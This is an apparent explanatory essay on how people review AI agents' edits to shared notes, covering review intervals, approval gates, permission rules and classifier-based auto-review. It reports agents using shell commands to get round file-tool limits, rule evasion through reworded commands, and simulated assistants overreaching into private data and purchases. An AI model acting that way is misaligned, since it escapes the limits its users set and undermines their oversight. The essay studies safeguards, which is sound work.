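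According to the guide, if reviewing the claims takes longer than ten minutes, people are proposing too many. This limit keeps the queue short, but it might also lead staff to hold back useful corrections. The guide describes one consultant's practice and gives no error counts. In its most detailed run, the consultant approved all three proposed rules in about a minute, so that run doesn't show whether the routine would catch a bad one.

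Batching fails if an urgent correction has to wait for the next session. The best interval between sessions depends on how quickly a wrong or missing entry could do harm.

### A second reviewer

Banks commonly require one employee to enter a large payment and another to release it, and the system stops the same person from doing both. This protects against mistakes and against fraud, since a dishonest employee would need an accomplice. But the second employee can catch a mistyped account number only by comparing the payment with the customer's instruction, because the first employee's entry contains the same error.

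The same applies to Ana and Tom. Tom should see the letter before he sees Ana's decision, or they may both approve without either of them checking it. A second reviewer usually isn't worth the trouble outside joint matters such as the home insurance.

Amazon is often cited as a recent example of a company adding reviewers because of AI, but accounts of what it did conflict. Its retail website had four serious incidents in one week in early 2026. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) describes internal documents, obtained by CNBC, in which senior vice president Dave Treadwell said the company would introduce "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the shopping site. *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* (The Decoder) relays a Financial Times report that junior and mid-level engineers now needed a senior engineer's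 approval for AI-assisted changes.

Amazon has denied, both to Fortune (2026) and in its own statement, that it introduced new approval rules for engineers who use AI tools. NDTV, citing Business Insider, reports a 90-day "code safety reset" on 335 critical systems, with two reviews for each change. Both accounts could be true if the two-review rule covers every change to those systems, whether or not an engineer used AI. Amazon does say that its cloud business made peer review mandatory for access to live systems after a separate incident. None of these accounts shows whether the extra review reduced outages.

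Shared notes can mislead people when they are out of date. In one of the retail incidents, according to Amazon, an engineer followed bad advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon says that no other incident involved AI tools, and that none involved code written by AI. A senior colleague might have stopped the change, but the wiki page would still have been there to mislead the next person. Opening the page wouldn't have helped a reviewer who didn't know it was out of date.

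### Review before publication on Wikipedia

The largest test of manual review for changes to a shared record comes from Wikipedia. Most language editions publish an edit immediately and remove it later if someone objects. Some use FlaggedRevs, a system that holds edits by newcomers and people without accounts until a trusted volunteer has reviewed them. Until then, readers see the last approved version. Editors can earn trusted status, which on German Wikipedia takes at least 300 edits, with comments on at least 30 of them.

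Tran, Champion and colleagues (2022), in *The Risks, Benefits, and Consequences of Prepublication Moderation*, compared the 12 months before and after 17 Wikipedia language editions adopted this kind of moderation. They counted an edit as bad if another editor later reversed it. The number of publicly visible bad edits fell by about 1.3 standard deviations of an edition's monthly count, and the number from editors without accounts fell by about 1.8.

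FlaggedRevs didn't clearly lead people to submit better edits, and it doesn't notify editors when a reviewer accepts or rejects their work. This suggests that an approval step alone may not improve an agent's proposals.

Many Wikipedians had feared that the wait would drive contributors away. The share of newcomers who came back for a second session fell by about 2%. Edits by people without accounts fell by 0.6 standard deviations. According to the paper, this second drop doesn't pass the stricter threshold for multiple comparisons, but the reported p-value (0.003) is below that threshold (0.00625), so the evidence for the drop may be stronger than the paper suggests. The study could easily have missed smaller effects in the other groups.

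For edits by people without accounts, the median review delay was two hours on German Wikipedia, which had almost 20,000 reviewers, and more than 13 days on Russian Wikipedia, which had about 2,400. The Wikimedia Foundation stopped new installations in 2017 because of technical problems and the staff time required. *Challenges in Restructuring Community-based Moderation* (Tran et al., 2024) reports that enthusiasm had waned as editors kept worrying about the health and growth of their communities.

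These results don't give a catch rate, because a false edit that reviewers approved and nobody reversed counts as a good one. Much of what reviewers stopped was vandalism, which is easier to recognise than a plausible misreading of a letter. The study shows that an approval step can keep recognisably bad entries away from readers with a modest drop in participation, if enough people are available to review them.

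### Planted errors

A household or office could plant errors in its real review queue, as researchers do in experiments. Software separate from the agents would occasionally insert a false proposal, such as a changed date with a link to a genuine letter. It would record Ana's decision, show her straight away whether she had caught the error, and withdraw the proposal even if she had approved it.

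Planted errors give Ana feedback that real errors rarely provide. They also make errors more common, so she has more reason to expect one. But if they are easier to spot than real errors, they will make her catch rate look better than it is. She may also start looking for the kinds of errors the software usually plants instead of reading the source. And if a planted error isn't successfully withdrawn, it leaves a false entry in the record. Reviewers should know that planted errors exist, or the first one they discover will damage their trust in the whole system.

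A household that plants one error a month would learn only roughly how well it catches errors. If Ana catches eight of the 12 planted in a year, her true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 35% to 90%. Measuring a rate near 60% to within ten points would take about 90 planted errors, which is realistic for a company with many reviewers.

### A ten-minute weekly review

Adding friction to every proposal would take too much time for each extra error caught. In Tao and colleagues' experiment, students who didn't accept everything took a median of 297 seconds when they had to give reasons and 121 seconds when they didn't, or about 22 seconds more per suggestion. If giving reasons raised Ana's catch rate by the same 24 points and one proposal in 100 were wrong, she would have to spend about two and a half hours writing more than 400 reasons to catch one additional error.

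*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of developers who use coding agents, recommends matching permissions to the risk of each action and making mistakes easy to undo. For notes, errors that cause serious harm before anyone notices them deserve the most friction.

Suppose that Ana and Tom meet every Sunday, and that the week's updates come as twelve proposals. Nine of them are routine:

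- a new number for the plumber
- a changed bin day
- a filed dishwasher manual
- a summary of the boiler service
- a move of Tom's dental appointment
- a preference for oat milk
- a repaired link
- a new photo of the electricity meter
- a tidier index page

They spend about 20 seconds on each, or three minutes in all. If the bin day is wrong, they will find out when nobody empties the bin.

The other three get about two minutes each. In this version, Ana's agent proposes the insurance line and the deletion of Tom's reminder in the same week.

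| Proposal | Why it gets extra friction | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Home insurance renews automatically | An error could cost a great deal and stay hidden for years | Ana opens the letter and writes down what it asks for before she sees the new line |
| Delete the reminder to renew the insurance | A deletion leaves nothing behind to reveal the mistake | Tom, who wrote the reminder, decides and gives a reason based on the letter |
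| All tradespeople need two weeks' notice | The agents would apply a wrong rule again and again | Tom tries to think of a case where the rule would do harm |

Ana writes "contact them to continue the cover", sees that the proposed line is inconsistent with this, and corrects it. Tom then keeps his reminder. He also thinks of a burst pipe, so he limits the rule about notice to the boiler engineer. The review takes nine of the available ten minutes. If the scan of the letter were missing, they would leave the first two proposals pending until they found it.

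The agent shouldn't choose which proposals get this treatment, because an agent that has misread a letter will probably classify its new line as routine. Ana and Tom can instead set fixed categories, such as insurance, tax and health, and include every deletion and every general rule. These categories will miss some errors, such as a wrong phone number for the plumber, which is usually harmless but matters when a pipe bursts.

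### Is friction a feature or an excuse?

Friction in a review is justified only if removing it would let more errors through, which people can measure. Making the reviewer work harder is not enough, since a slow page, a confusing menu and a third confirmation box all do that. Without this test, people who build awkward software can defend almost any delay by calling it deliberate.

Anthropic's Claude Code team uses a similar standard for code. Osmani, Lunt and Wang (2026) say in *How the Claude Code team does code review* that once the team's reviews were thorough, it began looking for the least human review time that doesn't raise "reverts or incidents". A revert undoes a merged change. This standard wouldn't expose the false insurance line, which could stay in the notes for years without causing a revert or an incident.

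An office could use planted errors to test whether requiring a typed answer from the source improves its reviews. It would require the answer for a random half of its important proposals, plant the same number of errors in each half, and compare the catch rates, the false rejections and the time spent. If the true catch rates were 35% and 59%, as in Tao and colleagues' experiment, the office would need about 64 planted errors in each half for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Ana and Tom, planting one error a month, would need more than ten years to reach the total of about 128.

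They will have to rely on evidence from larger groups and use their own judgement for the rest. Some cases need no experiment, though. If Ana has a direct link to the insurer's letter, she still reads the same letter but doesn't have to search the scans folder for it.

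## What does a manual step cost, and how often should it happen?

Ana and Tom's ten-minute Sunday review takes each of them almost nine hours a year. An approval step can also interrupt people, delay correct updates, and leave some copies of the notes out of date. The best time between reviews depends on how these drawbacks compare with the harm errors do in the meantime.

### Reviewing, waiting and interruption

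Agents keep getting faster at drafting changes, while reviewers mostly read them no faster than before. Boonstra (2026), a software engineer in Google's Office of the CTO, writes that the bottleneck in software has moved from writing code to reviewing and integrating it. A Google employee quoted in 404 Media's *Google Employees Internally Share Memes About How Its AI Sucks* lists "human review delays" as a bottleneck, along with testing, build times and slow infrastructure.

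AI writes more than 75% of Google DeepMind's production code, and people check every change before release, according to the lab's published figures as covered in the Russian-language report *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026). The share of code changes that the lab hands over entirely to agents rose from 7.5% in April to 11.9% in September. A person still had to edit the other 88% or so. That figure shows who does the work, so it doesn't measure the cost of review.

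McKinsey's *Where AI agents pay off* estimates that human oversight makes up 70% to 75% of the variable running costs of a banking customer service agent, while tokens often make up only 20% to 25%. On those figures, halving the oversight would cut variable costs by more than a third, compared with an eighth at most from halving the price of tokens.

The estimate is for a common type of agent and excludes fixed costs such as cloud infrastructure. A high share can reflect cheap tokens rather than too much oversight at a bank. In McKinsey's example of opening a bank account, two to four teams oversee the agents, and the total cost per customer still falls from $50–$150 to $10–$30.

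Proposals wait much longer as a reviewer nears full capacity. Suppose a reviewer can handle ten proposals a day on average. In the simplest model of a queue, where proposals arrive at random and take varying times to review, the average proposal spends 1/(10 − a) days in the queue and under review, where a is the average number arriving per day. The average is half a day with eight arrivals a day, one day with nine and two days with 9.5. With ten or more, the queue keeps growing.

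Stopping for approval can interrupt the person and delay the agent. If an agent stops at 11 pm to ask Ana a question, it may sit idle for eight hours until she sees the question at breakfast, even though the decision takes her 20 seconds. If the agent puts its proposal in a queue and moves on to other work, neither has to wait for the other, but the agent may build on a proposal that Ana later rejects.

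### What a slow sync does to errors and corrections

A manual sync delays corrections as well as errors, so it may not reduce the average time that a copy is wrong. Suppose Ana removes an error two days after it enters the shared context. With automatic syncing, Tom's copy contains the error for those two days. If he syncs once a week instead, his sync has a 2 in 7 chance of falling in that period, so he usually avoids the error. But if he does receive it, he keeps it for a full week.

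On average, Tom's copy therefore contains the error for 2/7 × 7 = 2 days, the same as with automatic syncing. This is true for any interval between syncs, provided their timing is unrelated to when errors enter. If Tom presses the button without reading the changes, he receives fewer errors but keeps each one longer.

Meanwhile, correct updates reach Tom three and a half days late on average. If Ana's agent replaces the plumber's old number on Monday, Tom's agent may keep texting the old one until Sunday. Tom accepts this divergence on every correct update in order to delay the few wrong ones.

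The balance changes if Tom reads the incoming changes, because he can then stop an error that Ana missed. It also changes if corrections reach him faster than ordinary updates. If Ana's correction arrives immediately, his copy contains the error for only about seven hours on average, because he has a 2 in 7 chance of receiving the error and, if he does, keeps it for one day on average.

A slow sync can also help when an agent acts on new entries as soon as they arrive. If Tom's agent would cancel an order within minutes of reading a false note, whether the note reaches Tom's copy matters much more than how long it stays there.

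### A model of periodic review

*When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) compares checks on AI agents with inspections of railway tracks and drains. Engineers decide how often to inspect these by balancing the cost of inspecting against the cost of finding a fault late.

A simple model works for shared notes. Suppose the agents' changes go live immediately and Ana reviews the notes every T days. Each review takes C minutes. Each day, r new errors enter the notes, and each error wastes h minutes per day until someone removes it.

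Assume for now that every review removes all the errors. An error is equally likely to enter at any point between two reviews, so it stays in the notes for T/2 days on average. The total cost per day is then

C/T + rhT/2

The first part is the cost of reviewing, which falls as reviews become less frequent. The second is the cost of errors, which rises. The total is lowest where the two are equal, which gives

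T = √(2C/(rh))

In an invented example, a review takes 15 minutes, a new error enters every five days (r = 0.2), and each error causes three minutes of trouble a day. The best interval between reviews is √50 days, or about 7. At that interval, reviews and errors each account for 2.1 minutes a day, or 4.2 in total.

The best interval changes slowly with the error rate because of the square root. If errors were a quarter as frequent, the interval would only double, to 14 days. With the lower error rate assumed earlier for Ana's and Tom's agents, 1% of three updates a day, it would be about 18 days. An approximate interval is good enough, since reviewing twice or half as often as the ideal adds only 25% to the total time, or about a minute a day.

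Reviewers miss errors, though, as the experiments on approval showed. Suppose each review independently catches a share q of the errors present. Catching a given error then takes 1/q reviews on average. The first review comes after T/2 days on average and each further review adds T days, so an error stays for an average of T(1/q − 1/2) days. Substituting this for T/2 gives a best interval of √(C/(rh(1/q − 1/2))), which is about 4 days if q is 0.5.

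Damage can also grow, because agents build new entries on wrong ones. Suppose the daily trouble from an error grows at a continuously compounded rate g of 20% a day. If each review again catches everything, the total cost per day is

C/T + rh(e^(gT) − 1 − gT)/(g²T)

This is lowest at 5 days with the same inputs. The table also shows the results if reviewers miss half the errors and the damage grows.

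| Assumptions | Best interval | Cost per day at that interval | Cost per day with weekly reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews catch everything, steady damage | 7.1 days | 4.2 min | 4.2 min |
| Reviews catch half, steady damage | 4.1 days | 7.3 min | 8.4 min |
| Reviews catch everything, damage grows 20% a day | 5.0 days | 5.2 min | 5.7 min |
| Reviews catch half, damage grows 20% a day | 1.9 days | 11.7 min | No limit |

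The last row has no limit because damage that grows 20% a day doubles in about three and a half days. If reviews are further apart than that and each removes only half the errors, damage grows faster than reviews reduce it. In a real household the growth would eventually stop, since there are only 40 notes that could be damaged. The 20% is a guess, like the other inputs, because nobody has measured how fast damage grows in a household's notes.

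### Where the model fails

**Reviewers who miss an error once tend to miss it again.** Ana would do about a dozen weekly reviews from early January to the end of March. If the false insurance line looked harmless to her in the first review, it would probably look harmless in the later ones too. Her chance of missing it every time is therefore probably higher than the 1 in 4,000 or so it would be if she had an independent 50% chance of noticing it in each review.

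Suppose instead that half of all errors are obvious to her and the other half are invisible, so her catch rate on new errors is still 50%. Frequent reviews then help only with the obvious half, for which the best interval is 10 days, compared with 4 if every review has a new 50% chance of catching each remaining error. A low catch rate is therefore a reason to review more often only if another look is likely to find errors that earlier reviews missed. The invisible errors keep accumulating at one every ten days, and finding them takes a different kind of check, such as opening the letters or asking Tom to look.

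**An error can be harmless until a deadline passes.** The false line about renewal causes no trouble until the cover lapses, and then it could cost a great deal. Entries with a deadline need their own review date, because reviewing at regular intervals doesn't ensure that somebody checks the policy against the letter before 31 March.

**Some harm is irreversible.** If the notes include instructions for babysitters, an agent shortening them could drop the line about a child's nut allergy. Restoring the line on Sunday wouldn't help a child who had a reaction on Friday. The model could include this as a very large expected loss, but the household would have to guess both the chance and the size of the harm. It is easier to have someone approve any change to that note before it goes live.

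**Part of the reviewing time doesn't depend on the interval.** If Ana spends 20 seconds on every proposal, her total time on them is the same whether she reviews daily or monthly. Only the fixed time she spends sitting down, opening the notes and recalling the context should count towards C. If 10 of the 15 minutes are reading time, C is 5 minutes and the best interval falls from 7 days to about 4. Shorter intervals also help because long lists tire people.

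### How a gate before each merge compares

In the model, changes go live first and Ana finds the errors later. A gate before the merge keeps an error out of the shared context if she catches it, but every correct change has to wait.

Suppose Ana opens the gate as often as she would have reviewed the live notes, and catches every error either way. With three updates a day and r = 0.2, about 2.8 of the day's updates are correct. For each day of waiting, letting errors in loses rh = 0.6 minutes a day, and holding back correct updates loses 2.8 times the time lost by delaying one update for a day. The two are equal when a day's delay loses about 13 seconds per update. Above that, the gate loses more time. The harm from delay depends on the update, since a preference for oat milk can easily wait a week but an hour is too long for a cancelled school pickup.

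Ana could avoid most of the delay by deciding on each proposal as it arrives, but she would be interrupted more often. With this kind of gate, someone still needs to review approved proposals periodically, because an error that gets through may never be checked again.

If the gate catches half the errors and each later review catches half of those that remain, the error rate facing the reviews falls from 0.2 to 0.1 a day, and the best interval between reviews lengthens from 4.1 to 5.8 days. Reviews and errors together then take up 5.2 minutes a day instead of 7.3. With three proposals a day, the gate is worth having only if each decision takes less than about 43 seconds, including the interruption. Ana can skim a proposal in that time, but she can rarely find and read a letter.

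Checking is worth much more when an error would be serious. If an error would cause ten hours of trouble, one proposal in 15 is wrong, and careful checking catches half of the wrong ones, then checking saves an average of 1/15 × 1/2 × 600 = 20 minutes per proposal. Opening the insurer's letter takes about two minutes. It therefore makes sense to require approval for the few kinds of entry where an error would be serious and leave the rest to a periodic review.

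### When to check a long task

The same trade-off arises within a single task. Zhou and colleagues asked when an agent should stop for a check during a task with many steps. They first watched eight people use commercial and open agents on five tasks each, including booking a hotel and turning invoices into a spreadsheet. Seven of the eight disliked checking only at the end.

When the result was wrong, people usually searched the log from the start for the first mistake. They told the agent how to fix it and waited while it redid everything from that point. The researchers call this the Confirmation–Diagnosis–Correction–Redo pattern, and their model assigns a time to each stage.

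Every step also has a probability of success. The model assumes that once a step goes wrong, all the later ones are wrong too, so a task with ten steps, each with a 90% chance of success, has a 35% chance of ending correctly. If a check finds an error, the expected time includes finding the first wrong step and redoing the work from there. An algorithm works backwards from the end of the task to choose the checkpoints that minimize the expected total time.

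In a simulated image-editing task with 16 steps, the best schedule had a check after nearly every step when the agent's accuracy was 70% or lower. At 99% accuracy, it had only one check, at the end.

The researchers tested their schedule on 48 people, who supervised a simulated agent with predetermined errors. Each person did three kinds of task twice, once with the scheduled checks and once with a check only at the end.

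| Task | Steps | Assumed accuracy per step | Time saved by scheduled checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online shopping | 8 | 87.5% | 17.4% |
| Image editing | 12 | 91% | 7.5% |
| *Overcooked* (a cooking game) | 16 | 93% | 15.6% |

Average time fell 13.5%, from 265 seconds to 229, and 39 of the 48 participants preferred the scheduled checks. People spent more time confirming, but less finding errors and redoing work. Each check was 38% quicker on average because there were fewer steps to think about. The checks cut the time by about 29% when the error came early in the task and by about 2% when it came in the middle, but added 4.5% when it came late.

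The savings would probably be smaller in ordinary use, because every trial in this comparison contained an error. At the accuracies in the table, about a third of tasks would have no errors, and the extra checks would only add time to those. The placement of the checks seems to matter less than their number. In simulations, the model's schedule was only slightly faster than checks placed at random with the best average frequency.

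The most useful finding for shared notes is that catching errors early helps. If Ana asks her agent to reorganise all 40 notes, she should check the first three or four before it continues, because a misunderstood instruction will affect the rest.

The result for 99% accuracy applies less well to Ana's agent, even though it is assumed to be right that often. A shared record has no final step at which to check everything. The model also assumes that users recognise an error whenever they check, but in the opening study people failed to identify an existing error in 5 of the 40 trials. In three of those, they could see that something was wrong but overlooked the first mistake because they expected the agent to correct itself later.

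Zhou and colleagues suggest updating the estimate of an agent's accuracy as the user sees it succeed or fail, so that checks become less frequent as the estimate rises. But an error that the user misses counts as a success. If Ana misses half the errors, she will think they are half as common as they are, and the interval she gets from the formula for periodic reviews will be about 40% too long.

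People can also misjudge how much checking a task needs. Participants wanted few checks on shopping because it seemed trivial, even though agents often failed at it.

### The case against approving every action

Some evidence suggests that people find a better way to supervise agents with experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyses millions of interactions with its models, including sessions in Claude Code. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval about 20% of the time. By 750 sessions, that had risen to more than 40%.

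Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops. Anthropic concludes that people move from approving each action to monitoring the agent and stepping in when necessary. It argues that a rule requiring approval of every action would "create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits".

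Among the company's own staff, average interventions per session also fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Fewer interventions didn't prevent better results, but the product was improving over the same months.

The study also suggests that people aren't concentrating their attention where it would help most. When agents acted through Anthropic's interface for developers, a person was involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. A long task has too many steps for anyone to approve them all. Both figures are probably too high, because the model that classified the actions sometimes identified human involvement where there was none.

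These figures don't measure what share of the agent's errors users caught. The rise in interruptions could mean that experienced users notice more mistakes, but only 32% of interruptions were to provide missing technical context or corrections. Another 17% came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. People who reach 750 sessions also liked the product enough to keep using it. Anthropic sells the product and benefits if customers accept more autonomy.

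Anthropic acknowledges that software is unusually easy to supervise in this way, because people can test the results before release. It expects the shift to be slower where checking the work takes as much expertise as doing it. This is often true of shared notes. To check the line about insurance, Ana has to read the letter, which is nearly all the work the agent did.

Monitoring also requires errors to be visible as they happen. A programmer can interrupt an agent that starts editing the wrong file, but someone watching an agent write "renews automatically" can't tell from the words alone whether the statement is true.

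The strongest argument against constant approval is that few actions are hard to undo. By the model's own classification, only 0.8% of the actions in the study seemed irreversible. Requiring approval only for those would stop the agent about once every 125 actions. For shared notes, though, the test for irreversibility would have to consider what a change could lead to, such as a lapsed policy, as well as whether git can reverse the edit.

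### Gates that save no money

An organisation may need a checkpoint even where the reviewer almost never rejects anything. In *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, an opinion piece in The Business Times, Wei You Pan of the database company MongoDB writes that a checkpoint may remain necessary for audit or accountability, and that a bank should be able to explain what risk each checkpoint controls. For example, a company might want the payroll manager to approve every change to the expense rules, because employees who lose money through a wrong rule need someone who can explain it and put it right.

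Pan suggests that an agent may not need approval to update an internal workflow within tight permissions, but may need it to reject a loan. However, the loan officer who reviews the rejection may rely on a record that an agent updated without approval. If the record is wrong, checking the decision against it will only confirm the mistake.

The law can also require oversight whether or not it saves money. According to the National Law Review, Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act covers high-risk AI systems, which include some used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. The text in the European Commission's *Article 14* requires the provider to supply such a system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, monitor its operation and remain aware of automation bias.

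These requirements apply "as appropriate and proportionate", and they don't make a person approve every output. *Article 14* is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although EU or national law can waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

Article 14 doesn't apply yet. It was due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which entered into force on 27 July, postponed the main duties for high-risk systems. The new date for stand-alone systems is 2 December 2027, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. For AI built into products already covered by EU safety law, it is 2 August 2028.

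Ana and Tom's notes on bills and appliances aren't in any of these categories. A system of agents that keeps notes on job applicants and uses them to rank the applicants may well be, and an employer using one should find out before December 2027. If the system counts as high-risk, the employer can't drop human oversight just because the reviewers rarely change anything. It would also need to give them enough time and information to notice when a note about an applicant is wrong.

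## Which steps can safely be automated?

A change to shared notes is safe to automate if someone would notice a mistake while it was still easy to fix. By this test, the repaired link among Ana's dozen edits is safe to automate but the line about home insurance is not, even though the same agent wrote both.

For most changes, the safety of automation depends on whether people can undo the change and anything they or their agents did because of it, how soon an error would show, and how many later decisions depend on the entry. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) sorts agents' actions by reversibility and by how much damage a wrong one could do. Those criteria may be enough for an email or a payment, whose effects tend to appear quickly. For notes, it also matters how soon an error would show, because people can't undo an error they haven't noticed.

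In the table, "automatic" means the change merges and nobody is notified. "Automatic with notice" means it merges immediately and the entry's owner gets a message with a way to reverse it. "Approval first" means it doesn't merge until a person approves it.

| Change | Can people undo it? | When would an error show? | What depends on it? | Route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Household** | | | | |
| Repaired link in the index | Yes | At the next click | Almost nothing | Automatic |
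| Meter reading, with photo | Yes | At the next bill | One bill | Automatic |
| New bin day | Yes, apart from a missed collection | Within a week | One reminder | Automatic with notice |
| School's new closing time | The note, but not a child's wait at the gate | The same day | Every pickup | Automatic with notice |
| Home insurance renews automatically | The note, but not a lapse in cover | Perhaps after years | Reminders, budget, claims | Approval first |
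| Shorter instructions for babysitters | Not if a lost allergy warning causes harm | Perhaps only in an emergency | Every evening out | Approval first |
| **Organisation** | | | | |
| Stock count copied from the warehouse system | Yes | At the next copy | Small reorders | Automatic |
| Meeting summary, linked to its transcript | Yes | When someone who attended reads it | Little | Automatic |
| Colleague's new phone extension | Yes | At the next call | A few calls | Automatic with notice |
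| New steps for booking a meeting room | Yes | At the next booking | Every booking | Automatic with notice |
| Mileage rate in the expense rules | Only by correcting every claim | Perhaps at an audit | Every claim | Approval first |
| Supplier's new bank details | Rarely, once a payment has gone out | When the supplier asks for its money | Every payment | Approval first |

When the school's closing time changes, it is better to merge the change and tell both parents immediately than to wait for approval. This is a close call. A wrong time could leave a child waiting, which would normally justify approval first, but holding back a correct update could do the same.

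Whether an entry needs human approval also depends on its use. A meeting summary can merge automatically if people use it only as a reminder. If an agent starts ordering equipment based on the decisions recorded in those summaries, each summary needs approval before it merges.

### Fixed rules and mechanical checks

Fixed rules can decide which of these routes each change takes. In Claude Code, allow rules let an action run, ask rules stop for the user's approval, and deny rules block the action. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and applies the first one that matches. Ana and Tom could deny all changes to the scanned letters, require approval for any deletion or any change in the insurance folder, and allow other edits. Changes in the insurance folder would still need approval even though the general allow rule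 also covers them, because ask rules come before allow rules.

The program enforces these rules, so they still apply if the model loses its instructions. But they match the form of an action, and one action can take several forms. In the documentation's example, a rule against "git push", which uploads changes to a shared copy, misses "git -C . push", which does the same thing. Of the 290 reports of misused files that Zhong and colleagues collected, 77 involved agents using shell commands to bypass limits on their ordinary file tools. Separate accounts with limited permissions, as described earlier for merges, are harder to get around.

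Rules also tend to loosen. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* points out that each click on "always allow" widens what an agent may do, but no principled mechanism narrows it again. By June 2026, about half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created their own allow rule for shell commands, according to Anthropic. Many of those rules were broad enough to let through almost anything.

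Mechanical checks can catch some false statements, which rules about folders can't do. Software can test whether a date exists, whether a budget adds up and whether two notes give different numbers for the same policy. These checks take little effort to run and give the same result every time. Huang and Zhou cite research in which models couldn't reliably correct themselves without outside feedback and did better with tools such as a calculator or a test suite.

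The false insurance line would pass all of these checks, since 31 March is a real date and the sums are right. A more useful check would require every policy with an end date to have a reminder before that date, even if the notes say it renews automatically. This would block the deletion of Tom's reminder without anyone having to interpret the letter. If the policy did renew automatically, the household would get one unnecessary reminder a year.

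### When people write the rules themselves

Yan tested whether people without software backgrounds can protect themselves with rules like these. The 113 participants supervised a simulated assistant through one day of email, travel and errands. It attempted 18 actions, 11 of which were necessary for the tasks they had given it. The other seven were *overreach*, actions that went beyond the request, such as reading bank transactions to help with a travel budget or buying a $25 lounge pass.

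One group approved or denied every action. For a second group, a model (Claude Sonnet 5) let some actions run and sent the rest to the participant. Before the day began, a third group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and reading private information. Actions outside those categories ran automatically.

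| | Human approval | Model review | User-written rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Average time, including writing rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

After adjustment, the rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than human approval (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). They also blocked 14.5 points less than model review, but that difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Necessary actions mostly went ahead in all three groups.

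The rules did so badly because most of them passed the decision back to the participants. People chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. Under the ask rules, participants were asked about 199 attempts at overreach and approved 133 of them. Those made up most of the 148 overreach actions that went through, and the other 15 ran under allow rules.

For private information, a "never" rule would have stopped two kinds of overreach without blocking anything useful. Participants couldn't know this in advance, and only 10 of the 35 chose it. "Ask" was a reasonable choice, but it protected them only if they said no when asked. Some had already told the researcher that the assistant should never take certain actions, yet when 56 of those actions came up under an "ask" rule, they approved 24.

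It is unclear why people approved more overreach under their own rules. The prompts had the same wording in every group. Haste probably isn't the reason, since the published totals work out to about nine seconds per prompt with rules and eight with human approval. The 39.6% in the table includes the automatic blocks for participants who chose "never", so it isn't inflated by their seeing fewer prompts. Perhaps writing a rule made people feel that they had already been careful. All three groups reported feeling highly in control.

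The model's 53.9% rate of stopping overreach depended partly on human decisions. The model sent people all seven overreach actions and three of the 11 necessary ones for approval, and participants approved 46% of the overreach. If the model had blocked everything it flagged, it would have stopped all the overreach, but also those three necessary actions.

The rules cut the number of prompts from 18.0 with human approval to 10.9, but didn't reliably save time overall. Writing them took about 31 seconds, judging from the totals. This only has to be done once, so the rules might save time over longer use.

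The day was scripted and nothing real was at stake. Yan added participants to the rules group after the first round of recruitment, so assignment wasn't fully random. However, the gap from human approval was even larger (25.0 points) among those recruited first. The four categories were also broad, so "allow" and "never" each had to cover very different actions, which may have pushed people towards "ask". Yan suggests letting software propose narrower rules based on repeated decisions, such as allowing messages to one particular person.

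An "ask" rule for the insurance folder would therefore protect Ana no more than the gate she already has. Rules that decide in advance what agents may do, such as "agents never delete a reminder", are the most likely to help.

### A second model as the reviewer

A second model can read every proposal without fatigue, and unlike a rule it can take into account what the words mean. But it may misread the same letters as the first model. Suppose each model misreads 1% of letters. If their errors were independent, both would misread one letter in 10,000. If the second model misreads half of the letters that the first misreads, both misread one in 200.

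*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* raises the related problem that an attacker's planted instruction may manipulate both the agent and the model that judges it. To make shared errors less likely, a household could use a reviewer model from a different developer, give it the letter without the first agent's proposal, and ask what the recipient has to do. Software would then flag any difference between the two answers for Ana, although the phrase "due for renewal" could still mislead both models.

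People and models can also share blind spots. In Anthropic's coding study, testers approved most of the dangerous commands, while automatic review blocked 89% of them. The testers refused about 15% of the commands that automatic review blocked, but only 6 of the 116 (5%) that it let through. Adding the human decisions to the automatic ones would have raised the number caught from 937 to 943. Some commands probably looked harmless to anyone who hadn't investigated them.

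### Automatic review in Claude Code and Codex

As of April 2026, a survey in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* had found no production system that relied on a model alone to decide whether an action was safe. That has changed quickly. In August, Anthropic made *auto mode* the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans, and in October it announced the same for most of its Claude apps. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a similar option called Auto-review.

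In auto mode, a separate model, the *classifier*, decides whether each risky action may run. Anthropic says the classifier first makes a quick check that errs on the side of blocking, then reasons more carefully about anything it flagged. Together, the two stages wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by the company's employees. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way or asks the user.

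Codex works inside a *sandbox*, which limits the files and websites its commands can reach. When it needs to go outside, another Codex agent reviews the request. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates how this reduces interruptions, using 10,000 actions at OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which denied seven. Codex found another way in four of those cases and stopped for the user in the other three, so people were interrupted three times instead of 720.

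The table combines both companies' results with the limits given in OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the product documentation.

| | Claude Code auto mode | Codex Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
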